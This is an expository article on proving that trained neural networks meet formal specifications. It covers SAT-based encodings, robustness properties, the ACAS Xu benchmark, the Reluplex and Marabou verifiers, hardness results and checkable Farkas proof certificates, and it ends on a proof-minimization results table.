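# Proving that trained neural networks meet a formal specification

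## What it means for a trained network to satisfy a specification

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Its methods come from program verification, which does the same for hand-written software. Interest grew in the 2010s, after researchers found that accurate image classifiers could change their answers after changes to a picture too small for the eye to notice. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because each test checks one input and even a tiny network has a continuum of possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them, provided that someone has first stated in a formal language what the network must do.

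Neural networks and program verification both go back to Alan Turing. As Albarghouthi recounts in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Turing proposed an early kind of neural network in 1948, and in 1949 he proved that a short program for computing factorials was correct. He proved a small lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Proofs about programs still look much like that. Whether proofs about networks can take the same form is a harder question, and the answer depends on what sort of object a network is.

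### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants. They are fixed once training stops, so the trained network is a function from a list of n real numbers to a list of m real numbers.

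A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(−x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

An input of 0.8 gives h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0 and y = 0.8. An input of −0.3 gives h1 = 0, h2 = 0.3 and y = 0.3. The network computes the absolute value of x. This is easy to see in a network this small, but no one could see it by inspection in a network with a thousand units.

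A specification for a network has the form "for every input in the set X, the output has property P". The condition on the input is called the precondition, and the condition on the output is called the postcondition. If X is the interval from −1 to 1, the example network satisfies the specification "y is below 1.5" but not "y is at most 0.5", because x = 0.8 gives an output above 0.5.

### Satisfaction, and the search for a violation

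In logic, a formula is a string of symbols that has no truth value until a structure gives the symbols meanings. The structure supplies a collection of objects and an interpretation for each symbol. If the formula is true in the structure, the structure satisfies the formula and is a model of it. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to language models.) For example, the laws of addition for an abelian group are a set of formulas whose models are the abelian groups.

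The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* entry also describes a second use of the same machinery, in which one fixes the structure, leaves some variables open, and looks for values that make the formula true. Among the integers, the formula v1 + v1 = v2 holds for the pair (−3, −6) and fails for (2, −4). A network verifier works in this second way, normally searching for variable values over the real numbers with their usual arithmetic and ordering. Albarghouthi, like most writers on solvers, calls a satisfying assignment a model, which agrees with the model-theoretic usage if the assignment counts as part of the interpretation.

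To test the claim "y is at most 0.5", one writes down a formula that describes a violation:

```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
and (x > 0 ⇒ h1 = x)    and (x ≤ 0 ⇒ h1 = 0)
and (−x > 0 ⇒ h2 = −x)  and (−x ≤ 0 ⇒ h2 = 0)
and y = h1 + h2
and y > 0.5
```

The first line gives the allowed inputs, the next three describe the network, and the last is the negation of the claim. The assignment x = 0.8, h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0, y = 0.8 makes every line true, so the formula is satisfiable. A solver reports SAT, and the input 0.8 is a counterexample. If the last line is y ≥ 1.5 instead, no assignment works and the solver reports UNSAT, which proves that y is below 1.5 for every allowed input.

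The standard way to decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X is to search for an x in X at which it fails, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes. The terms can confuse newcomers, because the network satisfies its specification exactly when the solver's formula is unsatisfiable. The field's common query language, VNN-LIB, takes the same approach. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as the question whether some assignment to the inputs makes all the listed assertions true at once. To prove a "for all" statement, a person therefore has to negate it first, and a mistake in the negation yields a correct proof of the wrong statement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticizes VNN-LIB for leaving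 this step to be done by hand.

### Why one answer is short and the other long

The number 0.8 is enough to disprove the second claim. Anyone can check this by running the network on it once and comparing the output with 0.5. They don't need to trust whoever found the number, or know whether it came from a solver, a random search or a lucky guess. Even for a network with millions of weights, the check takes a single run. The number is called a witness, which is an object that settles a question and that others can check without repeating the search.

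Testing individual inputs cannot prove that y is below 1.5, because even if a million of them satisfy the bound, infinitely many remain unchecked. The proof has two cases. If x is positive, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or negative, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Two cases suffice only because both units switch at x = 0. A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of units switched on and off, and at k = 300 that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations, and some can produce a certificate that no violation exists, which others can check. The problem is still hard in the worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving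 that no violation exists is harder still, because nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Since exact answers can take so much computation, many verifiers calculate with ranges. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2]. This is true, but it does not prove that y stays below 1.5, because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent when one of them is always zero. A verifier that relies on this calculation alone has to return "unknown".

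Two methods tighten the bound on y, and large verifiers use both. The first splits the input range at zero and repeats the calculation on each half, which gives y in [0, 1] both times. The second replaces each ReLU with a sloping line that lies above it. On this range, h1 is at most (x + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the x terms, which proves that y is at most 1 without splitting the range.

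A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. The calculation with plain ranges is sound but incomplete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe complete verification as repeated splitting until every piece has an answer or time runs out. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that reports "proved" after trying a million inputs and finding no violation is unsound, even if its answers are often right.

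Definitions of completeness vary. A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), calls a method complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. It treats guaranteed termination as a separate property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that the method recognise every true property as true. Albarghouthi also applies soundness and completeness to the formula that encodes the network. The encoding is sound if it includes everything the network can do, and complete if it includes nothing else. His example is the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU. Linear arithmetic cannot express the sigmoid exactly, but one can enclose the curve in boxes, so that for any input above 1 the formula allows every output between 0.73 and 1. A proof from such a formula still holds for the network, but a counterexample may not match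 the network's actual behaviour, so one has to run the network to check it.

### What proofs about programs take for granted

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* turned Turing's method of one lemma per instruction into a general system in 1969. Hoare started from the premise that one can in principle deduce all the properties of a program from its text. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when Q finishes. His rule of composition lets a proof follow the order of the program's text. If P{Q1}R1 and R1{Q2}R both hold, and P is true at the start, then R is true after Q1 and then Q2 have finished.

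Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program keeps a running remainder r and quotient q, and each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof depends on one equation, x = r + y × q, which is true before the loop starts and after every pass. That equation is easy to find because the programmer chose r to be the remainder and q to be the quotient, and the specification is also about remainders and quotients.

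The underlying principle, which philosophers of language call compositionality, is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) entry notes that people stipulate the syntax of artificial languages, including programming languages, and often design it to match the semantics. Logical formulas are also compositional, since the truth value of "A and B" depends only on the truth values of A and B.

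A network meets part of this standard, because its operators, such as the matrix product and the ReLU, have exact mathematical meanings, and each unit's value is computed from the values of the units that feed it. (The file formats are less precise. ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, has no formal semantics, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation covered the convolution operator, which is common in image networks, in a single vague sentence.) But a network may have no part that stands for something in the specification. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, without requiring any given unit to represent a distance, a remainder or a cat's ear.

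Hoare's rule of composition applies to the example, with the first layer as Q1 and the second as Q2, but someone has to supply the intermediate statement R1 about h1 and h2. "Both lie between 0 and 1" is true but too weak, while "their sum is at most 1" is strong enough. A reader who knows that h1 holds the positive part of x and h2 the negative part can think of the second statement immediately. We usually have no such knowledge about a unit deep in a trained network, so a verifier has to compute its intermediate statements numerically from the weights, and this step accounts for most of the computation in verification.

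Networks may still have meaningful parts. Philosophers have long argued over a similar point about connectionism, the theory that minds work like neural networks. According to the same encyclopedia entry, they tend to disagree about whether thought has meaningful constituents at all. Whether a particular network has meaningful parts is an empirical question. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a specification refer to the values inside a hidden layer, but the person writing the specification still needs something true and useful to assert about them.

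### Local robustness, the commonest specification

For many tasks the full requirement is impossible to write down. Engineers train a network to recognise cats precisely because nobody can define in mathematics which arrays of pixels show one. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, most often local robustness. Take a reference input x0 and a small radius ε. The network f is locally robust at x0 if

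```
for every x:  ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x0))
```

where class(f(x)) is the label with the highest score. The distance is usually the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula covers every picture in which no pixel has moved by more than 0.1.

Suppose the example network labels an input "large" when y is above 0.5 and "small" otherwise. With ε = 0.1, it is robust at x0 = 0.8 because it labels every input from 0.7 to 0.9 "large". It is not robust at x0 = 0.55 because 0.48 is within the radius and the network labels it "small". This is not a defect, because a classifier with two labels has to change its answer somewhere, and inputs close to that point will fail the test.

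Passing the test also does not show that an answer is correct. The formula above only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that gives every input the same label passes everywhere. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a stricter version that requires the correct label throughout the region. It takes the correct label at one point and assumes that the same label is correct for the neighbouring points.

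A more serious limitation is that these regions cover very little of the input space. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues studied MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A training image often has a misclassified variant close by (at distance 0.2 in their illustration), and a verifier can only certify a region small enough to exclude it. New images of the same digit tend to lie further away. Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), calls this way of writing specifications "simple but extremely overfitted".

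Geng and colleagues proposed describing inputs by the activation patterns they produce in the network. They recorded which ReLUs were on and which were off for nearly all training images of a digit, then proved that every input with that pattern receives that digit's label. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. A looser pattern matches more images of the digit but also more images of other digits. One loose pattern for the digit 0 matched 967 of the 980 test zeros and 20 images of other digits, while a stricter one matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit. The method increases coverage, but its patterns come from statistics about one network's units and don't provide an independent description of what a zero looks like.

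The choice of distance can also exclude inputs that should count as similar. A cropped photograph shows the same cat, and a sentence with one synonym swapped in means much the same, yet either may have coordinates far from the original's. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition.

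Some requirements cover many regions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers typically care about all the relevant regions, while most verifiers check them one at a time. Other requirements compare several runs of the network. A designer might want the estimated price of a house never to fall as its floor area rises, or any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie, to produce nearby outputs. The second requirement is a form of global robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a different kind of problem because a formula about one run cannot express it. The example network has this property because its output never changes by more than its input does.

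Cordeiro and colleagues classify local robustness as a geometric property, which does not depend on what the data represent. They distinguish it from domain-specific properties, where each input is a known quantity such as a speed or an angle and people who understand the task set the requirement. The field's oldest benchmark, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, has domain-specific specifications.

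## Aircraft collision avoidance: finding an input that breaks a rule

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, it issues an advisory to turn or to stay on course. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks sometimes perform better than the table because their outputs vary continuously. This continuity also means that simulated encounters cannot prove the networks safe, although earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million of them.

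The advisory depends on seven quantities. Two of them select which network to run: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers rounded to one of nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That makes 45 networks. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
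- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

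### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers a head-on encounter. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict":

```
1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800  and  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06  and  ψ ≥ 3.10
and  v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960
  ⇒  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Angles are in radians, so a ψ near π means the intruder points back at the aircraft. A violation is an input that meets the conditions but gives "clear of conflict" a score less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

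Property 8 applies to the single network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds. The intruder is behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course. With so much time left, the network should either continue the weak left turn or end it:

```
0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760  and  −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π  and  −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1
and  600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  and  600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
  ⇒  "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score
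```

### How Reluplex searches

Everything in such a query is linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method is a standard, efficient algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It starts with an assignment that may violate some of the variables' bounds and corrects the violations one at a time. To correct a variable that is out of bounds, it finds another variable that can change without leaving its own bounds and adjusts the two together. If no such variable exists, the constraints have no solution.

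300 ReLUs have far too many combinations of on and off to remove the ReLUs by listing them all. Katz and colleagues instead extended simplex so that the ReLU constraints, too, can be temporarily false. They gave each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, whose values can be inconsistent until the algorithm repairs them.

Their worked example has the same equations as the absolute-value network of the previous section. Write b1 and b2 for the values going into the two ReLUs:

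```
b1 = x     h1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = −x    h2 = ReLU(b2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The search below checks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x must lie between 0 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. This puts y below its lower bound, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h1 + h2, so it raises h1 to 0.5.
3. Now h1 is 0.5 while b1 is still 0, which breaks the first ReLU. The algorithm repairs it by raising b1 to 0.5.
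4. Since b1 must equal x, it raises x to 0.5.
5. Since b2 must equal −x, it lowers b2 to −0.5. The second ReLU turns this into 0, which is already the value of h2.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5 as the witness. Only step 3 goes beyond ordinary simplex, and the algorithm never had to handle the on and off cases separately.

Repair alone cannot settle every query. Let x range from −1 to 1 again and ask whether y can reach 1.5. Setting h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5 gives the right sum, but h1 = 1 requires x = 1 and h2 = 0.5 requires x = −0.5. Each repair breaks something else. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU, and when the count reaches five it splits the query in two:

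- If x is at least 0, the first ReLU is on. The value going into the second is −x, which is never positive, so the second is off.
- If x is below 0, the first ReLU is off and the second is on.

As the previous section showed, y is at most 1 in both cases, so the answer is UNSAT. One split settled both ReLUs, because fixing the sign of x for the first also fixed it for the second. Reluplex recalculates the variables' bounds as it goes, so that splitting some ReLUs can settle others in the same way. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined all the rest. Reluplex also uses the bounds to find which split caused a contradiction. If the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, the algorithm can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

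### The results in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers, CVC4 and Z3, answered none. Yices and MathSat answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The ten properties took much longer:

| Property | Requirement | Result | Total time |
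|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" at most 1500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 proved | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5 hours |
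| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8 | Previous "weak left", large vertical separation: "weak left" or "clear" | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Previous "weak right", intruder near: "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 6 hours |

The networks violated two of the properties, 2 and 8. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output did not match the lookup table's. Simulations had already hinted at this defect, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample proves that a network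 breaks a rule, but people still have to decide whether to change the network or the rule.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. At one of these inputs, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. Larger regions leave more ReLUs undecided, so the proof needs more splits.

### The same networks today

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, organizes the search as a tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the verifier first runs simplex on the linear constraints alone. If these have no solution, the query has none either (UNSAT). If they have one, the verifier checks whether it also satisfies the ReLU constraints. If it doesn't, the verifier splits on a ReLU and repeats the process on both branches. The tree can grow exponentially, so verifiers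 rely heavily on choosing splits well and on tightening bounds to avoid splitting. On ACAS Xu, Marabou can also produce checkable proofs of its UNSAT answers, which takes about 6% more time on average.

Today's fastest verifiers mainly use the range calculations from the previous section, usually run on graphics processors. One of them, α,β-CROWN, handles ACAS Xu by splitting the input region instead of the ReLUs, which works well because there are only five inputs. In a small enough box of inputs, most ReLUs are always on or always off, and the calculated ranges become tight.

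ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 queries, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Verifiers get 116 seconds per query, while the original runs took from seconds to days. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, is now a worked example in the documentation for MathWorks' commercial software, titled *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The example runs on an ordinary processor if the user has no graphics card.

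Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, takes existing queries, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It changes ReLUs that were always on or always off within the input region so that they switch between the two. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

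### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true. To build the network, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute for each clause

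```
t = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))
```

If p and q are 0 and r is 1, the clause is false and t = 0. In every other case, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU gives 0 and t = 1. The network adds up the t values, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

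The construction needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. For example, the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" contradict each other, yet both get t = 1 when p = 0.5. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these ReLUs exclude no value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange instead require |p − 1/2| = 1/2, which is true only for 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute this absolute value, as in the running example. Katz and colleagues later published their own repair.

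Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which must show that every violation has a short witness. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself, without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of which ReLUs are on as the witness. Once that list is fixed, only linear constraints remain, which are quick to solve. Verification is therefore fast in theory for any fixed number of ReLUs, however large the rest of the network is.

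Depth is not what makes the problem hard. Sälzer and Lange fitted the whole construction into one hidden layer and one output. For n variables, the network computes

```
y = (sum over variables of |x − 1/2|)
    − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals))
```

where a literal is a variable or its negation. With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and gets there only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts something for every false clause. So y can equal n/2 only if some assignment makes all the clauses true. The 2026 competition used similar networks to test the verifiers themselves, since the 3-SAT problem behind each one has a known answer.

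### Does random noise make verification easy?

These networks are artificial, and their weights fit together exactly. Trained weights are much messier, so typical networks might be easier. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this idea. An adversary picks the hardest instance it can, random noise slightly alters every number in it, and the algorithm's running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

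Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant. He proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which complexity theorists generally assume they can't. The proof again needs only one hidden layer.

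The proof uses 3-SAT problems in which either all m clauses can be true together or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, even when every problem is guaranteed to be one or the other. Soltanalian builds a network whose highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The highest output is therefore m/3 for a satisfiable problem and at most 0.3m for the other kind, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise shifts the output by an amount that also grows with m, but at this noise level the chance that the shift changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). If the two kinds differed by only one clause, the margin would stay the same size as m grew, and the noise would exceed it.

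This rules out the explanation that the hardness depends on exact coincidences among the weights. As Soltanalian says, it doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify. An adversary still chooses the starting network, and the noise barely changes it. Evidence about trained networks has to come from running verifiers, and a network's size alone doesn't reliably predict the result. Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks and timed out on four others with the same architecture.

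The problem becomes even harder if the weights are uncertain, for example because radiation might flip bits in an aircraft's memory. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that a verifier must then handle products of unknown numbers. Verifying even a network with no ReLUs, which is easy when the weights are fixed, becomes at least as hard as any problem in NP.

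### What a proved property means for the aircraft

A proof of property 3 shows that, for every input in the stated region, none of the 42 networks gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Any turn satisfies the property, including one in the wrong direction. The turn would also come very late, because the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. At the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second.

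Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the advisories and the aircraft's motion together. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The search usually took less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks' advisories turned it back in.

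Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified system that rounds the networks' inputs to a grid, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers only an aircraft at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. They found a collision in the original system when the aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second, just below the range of the first proof, in an encounter where the two aircraft were losing vertical separation. None of their 150 million random simulations of such encounters produced a collision when the aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

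## Checkable proofs that no counterexample exists

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust the verifier, a large program that may contain bugs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that tools in the annual competition have repeatedly given wrong answers. Most verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, and the errors can add up until a false claim looks proved.

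It is nearly infeasible to prove that a verifier as complex as Marabou is correct. People who build general-purpose logic solvers faced the same problem, so they made the solver write out a proof of each UNSAT answer and used a much simpler program to check it. If the checker is correct and accepts the proof, the UNSAT answer is right even if the solver has bugs.

### Farkas' lemma

For ReLU networks, these proofs rest on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Take again the claim that the output of the absolute-value network stays below 1.5. A violation would need h1 + h2 to be at least 1.5. The sloping lines above the two ReLUs supply two more inequalities, h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. With the variables on the left, the three inequalities are:

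```
 2h1 − x   ≤  1
 2h2 + x   ≤  1
−h1 − h2   ≤ −1.5
```

If we multiply the first two inequalities by 1 and the third by 2, then add all three, the left side cancels to 0 and the right side is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The result, 0 ≤ −1, is false, so no values of x, h1 and h2 can satisfy all three inequalities. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate. Checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic, regardless of how the verifier found them.

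Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the general form. For a system of inequalities Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, a certificate is a list of multipliers y such that

```
y ≥ 0       no multiplier is negative
yᵀA = 0     the variables cancel
yᵀb < 0     the right-hand sides add up to a negative number
```

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. If all the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so a checker can do the arithmetic exactly. With d variables, some certificate uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, even if the system contains thousands.

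The lemma applies only to linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear. In the example, the sloping lines replaced the ReLUs, and a checker would have to confirm that those lines are valid, which is easy because they follow from a fixed formula. If a ReLU's input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at most u(b − l)/(u − l). But on larger networks these lines are often too loose to produce a contradiction, so the proof has to split into cases.

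### Marabou's proof tree

Marabou's search forms a tree because it splits on ReLUs, and Isac and colleagues gave its proofs the same shape. Each branching point records the ReLU that Marabou split on. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector, which shows that the constraints along the path to that leaf cannot all hold.

Marabou's format differs slightly from the one above. It writes the network as equations with 0 on the right, and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. The Farkas vector has one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds up the results, and calculates the largest value the left side of the sum can take within the bounds. If that value is negative, the left side cannot equal 0, so the leaf has no solution.

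For the running example, the important equation is h1 + h2 − y = 0, and a violation needs y to be at least 1.5. A proof can split on the first ReLU:

- **First ReLU off.** Then h1 = 0, and h2 is at most 1. The left side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.
- **First ReLU on.** Then x is at least 0, and h1 is at most 1. The value going into the second ReLU is −x, which is never positive, so h2 is at most 0. The left side is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

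Both leaves carry the same vector, with a 1 for this equation and a 0 for every other.

In the second case, the step from "−x is at most 0" to "h2 is at most 0" depends on what a ReLU does, so linear arithmetic alone cannot justify it. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, which consists of the new bound, a Farkas vector that proves the bound it came from, and the name of the rule that connects them. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Another rule on the list goes from output to input, so if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. A lemma holds at the point in the tree where Marabou derived it and everywhere below that point.

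Most new bounds follow from the equations alone and need no lemma. Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times in one run, so storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps just two vectors per variable, one to justify the current lower bound and one for the upper bound, and replaces them when the bounds improve.

The checker goes through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of a ReLU in the network. It also checks that every lemma follows from the permitted rules and that every leaf contains a contradiction. It doesn't need a simplex algorithm or a strategy for choosing splits, and it never has to divide, which makes rounding less of a problem.

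Isac and colleagues tried this on properties 1 to 4 of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, 55 of which belonged to a single query. For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that each was UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although some of its certificates were wrong. Solvers like cvc5 perform poorly on whole networks, but a single leaf is a much easier problem, so they can repair a proof that Marabou has mostly finished.

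The low overhead of about 6% doesn't count the speed lost by switching off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. Isac and colleagues switched these off for the experiment because they had not yet added proof production to them. The figure is also for proofs that don't cover Marabou's simplification of each query before the search starts.

### Making the proofs smaller

The proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that ACAS Xu proofs contained an average of 302,021 vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each vector has one entry per equation, and these networks have several hundred equations. Marabou had 16 GB of memory and ran out on 57 of the 180 queries.

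Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether the final contradiction will need it, so many lemmas turn out to be useless. The first step of the minimization removes these by working backwards from each leaf. When the checker calculates the largest possible value of the left side, it uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of variables with negative ones. The algorithm finds the lemmas that supplied those bounds, then the lemmas those depended on, and so on. It deletes any lemma that it never reaches.

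The second step removes lemmas that the contradictions don't need. The left side only has to stay below 0, so if it is far below, the algorithm can remove some of the lemmas. In the running example, the left side was −0.5 at the leaf with the first ReLU on. The lemma there had lowered the upper bound on h2 from 1 to 0. Without it, the left side would be 0.5, so the proof needs the lemma. But if the violation had required y to be at least 2.5, the left side would have been −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could have been removed. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the contradiction disappears.

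These are the results on ACAS Xu. The first three rows are averages over the queries that every version of the method solved.

| | Original proofs | Unused lemmas removed | Slack used as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per proof | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Checking time | 66 s | 9 s | 8 s |
| Marabou's running time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| UNSAT queries solved | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Queries that ran out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |

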